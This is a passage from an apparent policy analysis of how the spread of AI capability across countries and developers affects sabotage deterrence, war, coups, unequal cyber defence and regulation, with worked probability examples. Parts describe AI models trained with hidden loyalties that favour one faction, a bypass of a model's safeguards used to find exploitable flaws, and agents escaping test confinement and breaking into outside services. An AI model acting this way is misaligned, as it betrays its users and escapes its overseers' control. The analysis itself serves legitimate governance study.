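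It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. If AI progress is gradual, no single training run creates superintelligence, and each step looks too small to justify the risk of attacking. A state that waits for proof could act too late, since the developer can copy a finished model to many places within hours. A clear limit, such as a ban on letting AI systems improve themselves without human approval, would help only if outsiders could tell when a developer crossed it.

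Covert sabotage is also poorly suited to deterrence. Mueller notes that untraceable attacks make it hard to threaten punishment. The victim may not even know it was attacked, or may mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* raises a more serious long-term problem, which is that better surveillance and security could make it almost impossible to sabotage frontier projects secretly. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

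The best answer to the threshold problem is that a state has options between war and doing nothing. It can start with a small cyber attack that delays a project by a few weeks, then use the delay to demand inspections. This lowers *E* and makes a mistake less harmful. But it works only if the victim sees a small attack as a warning rather than the start of something larger, and if small attacks still succeed against well-protected projects.

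Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, examine what the proposal would mean for American policy. Mazarr and Mueller have also put forward alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, model their strategy on Cold War measures that made a first strike less attractive. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve little and the country would not have to interrupt its own progress.

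These alternatives conflict with MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal depends on AI projects being vulnerable, because the threat of sabotage cannot deter a project that nobody can disable. Frelinger and Mueller want to remove that vulnerability. If only the United States succeeded, China could no longer sabotage US projects and might feel less secure. Resilience reassures both sides only if each believes it can tolerate the other's lead. This is why Frelinger and Mueller see the belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as the source of the danger.

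The distribution of compute would also make sabotage deterrence uneven. The United States has far more AI data centres than any other country, so China would have more targets to disable, while an attack on a few large Chinese sites could remove a bigger share of China's capacity. So far, China's known responses to the American lead have been to copy models, build its own chips and negotiate. These responses are weak evidence against MAIM, because successful covert sabotage might never become public and neither side may yet be near the capability level at which MAIM predicts an attack.

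### Taiwan's chip factories

AI is tied to the dispute over Taiwan, which could already lead to war. Taiwanese factories make the most advanced American AI chips, so a blockade or invasion would interrupt the supply that the American lead depends on. In theory, if China expected to fall further behind each year, it might want to stop American progress this way.

A war that disrupted Taiwan's chip supply would badly hurt China's economy. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others, and modeled both a shock in Taiwan and a separation of the US and Chinese economies. However, the estimate measures economic exposure, not which country would lose more of its ability to train frontier models.

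A war over Taiwan could stop the United States' lead over China in AI from growing by destroying the island's chip factories, but it would not quickly close the gap. The United States would keep the chips it already has, which give it at least a sevenfold advantage. At its expected 2026 rate of production, Huawei would need more than 25 years to match a single year of Nvidia's output.

American export controls could weaken China's economic reasons for restraint over Taiwan. If China cannot buy advanced chips from Taiwan, it loses less if the factories there close, and it is building its own chip industry to reduce its dependence. The effect is probably small for now, because most semiconductors go into cars, phones and machinery rather than AI data centres. It would grow if the controls extended to ordinary chips or if China became largely self-sufficient.

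China's claim to Taiwan is much older than modern AI, and the main causes of a war over Taiwan would probably be political. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi urged the United States to handle the Taiwan question properly, and Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AI could affect the timing of an attack or raise the stakes for both sides, but there is no good evidence that it would be the reason for one.

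### Mistaking an AI agent for a state attack

A war could also begin by accident if a government mistakes an AI agent's intrusion for a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents broke into outside services in 2026. Afterwards, the researcher Christopher LaRoche thought it unclear how the American and Chinese governments could assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents reached sensitive infrastructure in either country, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

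A denial alone would tell the victim nothing, because an attacker would deny responsibility too. Evidence that is hard to fake is more useful. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. An innocent state would hand over convincing computer logs 90% of the time, and a guilty one could produce convincing false logs 20% of the time. If the logs arrive, the probability of a deliberate attack falls to

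(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

Shutting down the agent while the victim watches would lower it further. But governments may not want to show a rival how their companies' systems work, and a company may need days to find out what its own agents have done.

The spread of AI capability has a mixed effect on this risk. If AI agents in many countries can break into foreign networks, accidents will be more frequent and their source harder to identify. Someone in a third country could run a Chinese open-weight model and make it look as though China were responsible. But a government that knows there are many possible culprits has more reason to investigate first, whereas if only two countries have such agents, each may immediately blame the other.

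An intrusion is most dangerous during a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and have little time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on its recommendations. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The danger is plausible, but nobody has a sound basis for estimating its probability.

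### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments took their first formal step against such accidents at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced, in a fact sheet, a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed both.

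Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to the Chinese account, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, a broader statement that does not mention military decisions.

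| Point | Date | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | White House and Chinese foreign ministry |
| AI dialogue, to meet by November | September 2026 | White House and Chinese foreign ministry |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | November 2026 | None; Bessent described it in an interview |
| AI to remain under human control | November 2026 | Chinese account of Xi's remarks |
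| More cooperation on AI, and an action plan for "strategic stability" | November 2026 | Chinese summary of the meeting |
| Talks on nuclear risks and proliferation | November 2026 | Joint declaration with Russia |

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported on 20 November that the White House had not yet published its own summary of the meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* also relied on the Chinese summary for the pledge of more cooperation on AI.

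Bessent's wording leaves room for disagreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to major military operations. A cyber attack or a drone strike might involve a military decision without being a major operation. He also did not explain what human involvement requires. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI system's plan is involved but has little control over the result.

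The incident channel also has gaps. Berkowitz notes that the two sides have not made clear which incidents they would use it for or what they would tell each other. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. A hotline could still help before the two governments settle these questions, because a quick call gives both sides a reason to wait. It would help much more if they had already agreed on what evidence to exchange after an intrusion.

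The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day affirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) reports that it also covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts. Croucher does not list AI among its subjects and notes that it never names Taiwan. The nuclear talks could still reduce the risk from AI indirectly, because a state that trusts its own deterrent fears a rival's AI advance less. China had previously resisted arms control talks because its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

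These agreements were possible while the United States had a clear lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A lead may therefore make the leader more cooperative while making the follower more anxious, so a government could misjudge stability if it looked only at the size of the gap.

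### What the spread of nuclear weapons can teach

Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan had the best-known debate on whether the spread of a dangerous technology causes war. Waltz argued that more nuclear states could make the world more peaceful, because leaders become cautious when an enemy can destroy their cities. Sagan replied that the military organisations that control the weapons have accidents, follow rigid routines and may favour preventive war. He also doubted that every new nuclear state would protect its weapons well enough to discourage a first strike.

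The history of nuclear weapons gives mixed evidence on whether they deter war. No nuclear state has used them against another, even though several have been bitter enemies. But India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. And in 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to prevent Iraq from building a bomb, so trying to acquire nuclear weapons can provoke an attack before they deter anyone. The record covers only nine nuclear states and one period of history, and a single nuclear war would have changed the conclusion.

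The comparison with AI fails first on deterrence. A small nuclear arsenal that survives an attack can deter a much larger one, so a state doesn't need to match its rival's arsenal. A weak AI system gives its owner no comparable power to punish the owner of a strong one. Waltz's reason for optimism therefore doesn't apply to the spread of AI, except where the states involved already have nuclear weapons. Sagan's worries about organisations apply better, because companies have already lost control of agents they meant to confine to tests.

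AI also spreads differently from nuclear weapons. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI and Geopolitics* that AI lacks the chokepoints, such as control over scarce materials, that help governments stop nuclear proliferation. This is still true of open-weight models, but the paper's claim that computing power is widely available is less accurate now, since frontier training depends on advanced chips that few companies own. Governments can therefore still slow the entry of new frontier developers.

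Deterrence also requires someone to retaliate against, and the threat of nuclear retaliation does little to deter an anonymous attacker with no territory. For this reason Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries less about an AI-armed great power than about individuals and small groups who might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation despite their rivalry, and Fearon thinks the United States and China may share a similar interest in preventing these attacks. Cooperation would be harder than it was on nuclear weapons, because the biological tools involved also have enormous peaceful uses and governments would struggle to monitor them.

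## Testing whether concentration carries its own risks

Nuclear non-proliferation leaves the weapons with a few governments, and everyone else has to trust those governments not to abuse them. Restricting advanced AI would create a similar dependence. A small group could use AI to seize power in its own country, or one country could come to dominate the rest. People without the best models could also be unable to protect their computer systems from people who have them. An assessor who counts only accidents, misuse and racing will miss these risks of concentration and nearly always prefer fewer holders of advanced AI.

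### How a small group could seize power

A coup needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep working and technicians have to run the phone networks, so the plotters fail if enough people refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss three ways AI could help a few people seize power without this cooperation: systems loyal to them, hidden loyalties and exclusive access.

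Openly loyal systems are the simplest case. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the president rather than the law. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation. The danger would become obvious only when the president gave an illegal order and no human was left in the chain of command to refuse it.

A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve all its users but secretly favours one person or group. Someone who controls its training could build in that loyalty. If ministries and the armed forces then adopted the model, whoever it favoured would gain influence over all of them at once. Independent experts might find the loyalty first. If each team that examines the model has a 30% chance of detecting it, one team misses it 70% of the time, but five teams using different methods all miss it only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Forethought's research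 note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging Western developers into a single project would make hidden loyalties easier to conceal, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose them.

Exclusive access lets a few people use a much stronger model than anyone else has, for example to plan a coup or hack their opponents. Forethought expects competition to limit this, since a company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to rivals. Events in 2026 partly support that view. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for only about two months before a public OpenAI model matched its general level, though two months would still be long enough for a coup if the model could support one.

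A developer can also check the state's power by refusing certain uses of its models, but this check looks weak in the United States. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the defence department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a step it had never taken against an American company. In June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. These measures show that having several suppliers can help a government get round one company's refusal, even though it also makes it harder for any one company to seize power. Neither measure is evidence of a planned coup.

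### Whether rival countries would stop a coup

Rival countries would probably be only a limited check on a faction that took control of one country's AI. A rival with equally good models could expose the plot, offer technical help to the legitimate government and defend itself against attack. It could do much less to remove the faction afterwards, especially from a country with nuclear weapons. The rival also might not want to remove it. Before the 1973 coup in Chile, the United States spent years secretly working against the elected government that the army overthrew.

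Independent developers inside the country are better placed to help. Their models are already in use there, and their staff can testify before courts and legislators. For this risk, five developers in one country may be safer than five countries with one developer each. This protection disappears if the head of government controls all five. Forethought expects several projects to keep more distance from the government than one would, partly because a single president would have to supervise them all.

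Foreign rivalry can also weaken domestic checks. A leader can cite a foreign threat, real or not, to justify emergency powers over AI companies. A faction that used AI to seize power would have few people to supervise the systems it relied on. If those systems had goals of their own, the coup could become an AI takeover. No AI-enabled coup has happened, so all of these claims rest on reasoning about how coups work and on comparisons with coups carried out without AI.

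### Domination by one state

Some people who worry about domination by one state mainly fear an authoritarian leader who would use a lasting lead in AI to suppress opponents at home and coerce other countries. This fear is a large part of Anthropic's case for a democratic lead. Others fear any leader whom nobody can check. Elections and courts restrain a democratic leader partly because officials and soldiers enforce the results and rulings. If AI systems that obey the leader replaced those people, a country's democratic past would offer much less protection. Foreigners would have little protection in either case, because they cannot vote in the dominant country's elections.

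The two worries can pull in opposite directions. Let *q* be the probability that a democracy leads, *d* the probability that its leader then escapes all checks, and *a* the probability of lasting tyranny if an authoritarian state leads instead. The total risk of tyranny is

*q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *a*.

Suppose *q* is 80%, *d* is 5% and *a* is 50%, which gives a risk of 14%. The democracy then merges its developers into one national project. This raises *q*, its chance of leading, to 90%, but also raises *d* to 15%. The risk increases to 18.5%, although the authoritarian state is now half as likely to lead. With these invented numbers, the merger reduces the risk only if *d* stays below 10%. Someone who considers only the authoritarian danger would support the merger at any value of *d*.

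To dominate, a leader must also turn its lead into lasting power before others catch up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence becomes a de facto world government, if AI research by AI systems produces a large enough jump in capability. It also considers the possibility that bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. A lead of six or seven months would be decisive in the first case but fairly unimportant in the second. By Fearon's argument about nuclear retaliation, the danger is smaller still, except for countries without nuclear weapons.

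*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the forecasting programme African Futures and Innovation, argues that rivalry between two equals is safer than dominance by one. It points out that the only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so while no other country had them. It argues that parity between the superpowers then prevented their use and led to treaties, and that AI governance will probably need parity too. The paper does not favour spreading AI capability in general, since it also calls for an end to open-weight models at the frontier.

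The nuclear history supports this less well than it seems. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, but it did not use the bomb again after 1945. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States, so the ability to retaliate mattered more than parity. A weaker AI system does not provide that ability. The governance argument is more persuasive, because China would have little reason to accept rules that made American dominance permanent. Even so, the two governments reached their first agreements on AI while the United States was ahead.

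### Who could use Mythos to defend themselves

The restricted release of Mythos in 2026 is the best-documented case of unequal access to AI for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that selected organisations could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for a general release. In June it released the model's successor as Mythos 5 for trusted defenders and as Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, for everyone else.

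| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: 11 named partners, all American, and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic begins adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5: a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5: the public |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5: no customers. Some partners keep Mythos Preview |
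| 26 June | Mythos 5: selected American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5: users worldwide |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1: security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

Most foreign organisations therefore waited at least eight weeks longer than the American launch partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new members as mainly suppliers of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and healthcare. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 of their countries, all friendly to the United States and none in Africa or Latin America. Techzine, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency also gained access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools.

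On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Because Anthropic could not immediately check its customers' nationality, it cut everyone off. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to Techzine, some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview.

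According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws, with working attack code for one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order kept allied defenders from using a model because of an ability that anyone could already get from a Chinese one. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

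Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, while foreign partners were still waiting on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed that day's decision to relax the controls. The next day Anthropic announced that it had restored access to both models, but it gave no separate date for foreign partners. Chatham House recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access days later.

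*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Foreign defenders could not rely on switching from one American developer to the other, because both were subject to the same government. Chatham House also warns that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about what the models can do.

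### How much the defenders lost

Exclusion matters less where defenders use the same software. When Mozilla repairs its Firefox browser, users in Nairobi and Beijing benefit as well as those in California. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox using a weaker model. But no American partner will examine the software that a foreign power company or tax office wrote for itself, so those organisations needed their own access.

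Repairing flaws had also become slower than finding them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. An excluded country with too few programmers to make repairs might therefore have gained little from earlier access. However, many of the reports were only weeks old, so the share repaired probably rose later.

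In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details needed to check. If he is right, the excluded defenders lost less than Anthropic's announcements suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute did find a large jump in hacking ability, but carrying out an attack is a different skill from finding a flaw.

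Chinese defenders had no official access before July. Their disadvantage probably lasted about four months, until the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at producing working attacks. That model also helped defenders in every other excluded country, and attackers everywhere. Countries outside the American group therefore have a reason to want open-weight models, even if these models raise the global risk of misuse.

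China's leaders also worry about what Americans might do with the models. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, the minister for state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. The worry has some basis, since Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Martin also notes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels by September without a proportionate rise in attacks. The case shows that access to defensive AI can be very unequal, but it isn't an example of that inequality causing a catastrophe.

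### A single Western project

Some proposals would concentrate AI development much further by merging the leading American developers, perhaps with those of allied countries, into one project. Forethought tentatively concludes that such a merger would probably do more harm than good. It describes its analysis as rough and thinks nobody should be confident that a merger would help.

A merger would end the competition between American companies, which puts at least as much immediate pressure on them as competition with China does. Forethought doubts this would help much, since teams inside the merged project might still compete and a government could restrain separate companies by law. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research partly to appear more responsible than their rivals.

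How a merged American project would affect the race with China depends on how China responds. As a rough guide, the Institute for Progress's figures make each doubling of compute worth 3.25 months of progress. If five equal American companies pooled their chips, the merged project would gain 2.3 doublings over any one of them, or about 7.5 months. If China then merged four equal developers, it would gain two doublings, or 6.5 months. The American lead would grow by only one month, and both countries would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Bureaucracy could cancel out that gain. Forethought adds that China might try harder to steal the American models or even blockade Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to slow down.

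Merging projects should improve security in some ways, because thieves would have fewer organisations to attack and the government could provide its best protection. But the merged project would be a more valuable target, so serious attacks might come earlier. Very large projects also employ more people and use more buildings, which gives spies more ways in. Forethought therefore expects a merger to protect better against criminals than against China, which has the resources to keep trying.

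Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would face no Western competitor, would have less reason to sell its best models and would work closely with the government. The government could require the project to license its models to many companies and forbid it to fund political campaigns, but the government could also drop those rules later. A company in a competitive market has a more durable reason to sell good models, because it loses money if it stops.

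This conclusion depends on judgements that others may not share. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. A reader who thinks takeover is much more likely could accept a greater risk of tyranny in exchange for more careful development. Forethought also assumes that a government could regulate several companies well. The first attempts in 2026 were weak. An executive order in June asked companies to voluntarily submit models for testing 30 days before release, and lobbying had reportedly cut that period from 90 days. But the same government would be in charge of a single project, so poor regulation is not a clear reason to prefer that approach.

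A single project is not inevitable either. If the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of building it, two projects can both make a profit. A government can also work with several companies through defence contracts. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project that several governments would run together, and its *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for one. Shared control could make domination by one state less likely, but only if no member could take over the computers or expel the others. Forethought presents both papers as unfinished work.

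### One project, a few or many

The table compares one Western project, a few Western projects under common rules, and many independent developers around the world. In the first two cases, China develops AI separately. The last column lists a grade for the evidence.

| Risk | One project | A few projects | Many projects | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | No Western rivals, but China may speed up | Depends on whether the rules apply to all | Hardest to restrain | Formal models, games and company decisions |
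| Theft and misuse | Fewest places to steal from, but the most valuable target | Manageable with strict security | Most access for attackers | Real cyber attacks and controlled tests |
| Loss of control | Fewest chances to fail, but few outside critics | More chances to fail and more critics | The least careful developer matters most | Real incidents, none of them a takeover |
| War | Most alarming to an excluded rival | Depends on the gap between countries | Less fear of one leader, but more accidents | Theory and nuclear history |
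| Seizure of power | Highest | Lower if projects are independent of the government | Lowest | Argument and past coups |
| Domination by one state | High | High if all the projects are in one country | Lowest | Argument and nuclear history |
| Unequal defence | One gatekeeper | Several sellers, but perhaps one government | Widest access for defenders | The Mythos case |

No column is best in every row because the power to exclude people has both good and bad uses. A project that can keep its model from terrorists can also keep it from foreign hospitals or the political opposition. Giving the opposition a copy that nobody can withdraw makes it harder to keep the model from terrorists.

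People who weigh the same two risks can disagree about how many AI projects are best if they assume different odds that each project will cause a disaster. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, and the chance that someone seizes power is 10% with one project and halves with each further project. Adding the two risks gives roughly 12% for one project, 8% for three and 18% for ten, so a few projects are best. If each project instead has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the totals are 20%, 30% and 65%, and one project is best. Developers' failures are correlated, so extra projects would add less disaster risk than these figures suggest. Nobody has measured the probability of either danger.

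Some designs try to combine the advantages of having one project and having several. Forethought suggests that a single project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several projects could remain separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought also suggests making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one, to limit its lead. It thinks the quality of such rules matters more than the number of projects. Each design needs an authority that can enforce the rules against the world's most powerful AI developer, and that authority would itself need checks.

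## Weighing geography against other risk factors

A rule that every AI developer had to follow, or a safer training method that they all adopted, would reduce the risk from careless developers in every country at once. If such measures can provide most of the risk reduction needed, the geographic distribution of AI capability is a secondary factor, and governments should spend little effort on changing it. Four arguments support that conclusion, but they start from such different views of AI that few people could accept them all.

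### The case that geography is secondary

A model is no more dangerous in Beijing than in San Francisco if its developer trains it the same way, guards its parameters equally well and makes the same decision about releasing it. Let *G* be the distribution of capability and *F* the set of factors it acts through, such as safety effort, security and release policy. The claim is that once an assessor knows *F*, knowing *G* adds nothing:

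P(*C* | *G*, *F*) = P(*C* | *F*).

A government that can change *F* then doesn't need to change *G*. It can require safety tests, pay for better security or restrict open releases. Their effects are also easier to predict than those of an export control, which has to work through several uncertain steps. Safety grades support the argument, since those of the best and worst American companies are further apart than the American and Chinese averages.

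The equation holds only if *F* includes every factor through which distribution affects risk. Safety effort, security and release policy do not cover war, which depends on what a state expects its rival to do, or coups, which depend on how many people can refuse to cooperate. An assessor can add fear of rivals and checks on power to *F*, but governments cannot change those as easily as they can require a test. The equation also does not show that geography has a small effect. Geography could be the main cause of a catastrophe even if it acts only through other factors, just as a drought can be the main cause of a disaster even though it kills only through thirst, hunger and disease, each of which has its own remedy.

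Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a different reason to ignore location. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI would develop goals that conflict with humanity's and would easily win the conflict. They expect everyone to die if anyone "anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. On their view, a careful American developer would be as deadly as a careless Chinese one. If a lone developer had a 99% chance of causing a takeover, more developers could add at most one percentage point to the risk.

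A Lawfare review calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last question matters for geography even if they are right about the other two. Serious accidents with weaker systems could persuade governments to stop development, and the number of governments that need persuading depends on where the developers are.

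Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a powerful tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its effects to take decades. Electric generators barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's risks to come mainly from its use rather than its development, which would give regulators time to respond.

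They also see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards, because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose risks fell on the people living nearby.

Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they argue from the balance between attack and defence. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws far faster than people can. These programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on AI can delay the spread of a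 dangerous capability by a few months at most, whereas better defences work wherever an attack comes from.

A formula that the Federation of American Scientists uses makes the point compactly:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

If wider access to AI doubles the threat from attackers but better defences halve society's vulnerability, the risk stays the same.

The agent incidents of 2026 weaken part of this case, because the attack on Hugging Face arose during AI development rather than use, and the breach of an Australian health portal crossed a border. The argument for stronger defences holds up better, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested too little in them and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain at real risk. Countries also differ in the money and skills they can devote to defence, so the spread of a hacking capability could do the most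 damage in those that had no part in developing it.

The remaining argument concerns timing. If a danger appears at a certain level of capability, the leading developer meets it first. Let *p*ₗ be the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe at that level and *p*ᶠ the follower's. Let *d* be the chance that, before the follower arrives, people learn enough to prevent its failure. The total risk is

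*p*ₗ + (1 − *p*ₗ) × (1 − *d*) × *p*ᶠ.

If both developers have a 30% chance of failure, the follower adds 10.5 percentage points to the leader's 30% risk when *d* is 50%, and 4.2 points when *d* is 80%. On these invented numbers, making the leader safer is the better use of effort.

This argument is persuasive for a single follower that learns from the leader's mistakes. But followers can't learn from accidents that the leader conceals, and there may be many followers. Seven followers passed 155 points on Epoch AI's index within about eight months of OpenAI. With *d* at 50%, seven followers would add 32 percentage points, assuming that the lessons help either all of them or none.

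### Laws stop at borders

Directly changing developers' safety effort requires authority over them. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and treat their failures as independent for simplicity. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%. A law that halves each developer's chance of failure reduces the total to 23% if all five must obey it. If two of them are in a country without such a law, the total falls only to 31%. The location of those two developers alone removes more than two-fifths of the law's benefit.

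The loss is not inevitable, because the other country might pass a stricter law. *China won't win the AI race*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that the Chinese government could be quicker than the American one to stop a system that nobody controls, because it would see the system as a threat to its own power. The post notes that China refused Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States lifted a ban on them, and that it publicised court rulings protecting workers from replacement by AI. Both decisions suggest that Beijing will sacrifice some speed for other goals, but neither concerned loss of control. The post also cites the Chernobyl nuclear disaster as a reason for doubt, because officials in an authoritarian state may hide problems to avoid blame.

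Many governments could not yet enforce such rules. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they reviewed had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how organisations deploy AI. The same was true for data, supply chains and open-source models. The review used public information up to the end of August 2026 and left out military AI, so some countries may be better prepared than it suggests. Still, most of these governments had not shown that they could follow the advice to "change the factors directly".

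### Agreements with more parties

An international agreement could extend a rule to every developer, but each additional country is another that might refuse. If each country had an 80% chance of accepting a rule, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 64% with two countries and only 33% with five. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the large and growing number of companies, universities, states and open-source groups makes AI harder to coordinate than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

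These percentages are too pessimistic if the first members can reward or pressure the rest. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that the United States and China would initially govern alone, though other members would also have to comply. They limit who governs because an agreement is easier to adjust when few parties must approve each change. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under the threat of sanctions.

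Agreements that leave some countries out can still be useful. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends starting with groups of companies or pairs of countries, since even partial coordination makes it easier for members to predict one another's responses. It argues that starting now with an imperfect arrangement is better than waiting for a perfect one. Partial agreements work well for reporting incidents or sharing safety tests, because two countries gain from doing so even if a third stays out.

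A complete halt is much more sensitive to countries that don't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The time gained from a bilateral agreement therefore depends on how capability is distributed outside the two leading countries. Catching up with today's frontier would not immediately produce superintelligence, however, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long that further step would take.

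Even a bilateral halt looks distant. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump declared during his November 2026 visit to Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

### A limit on every remedy

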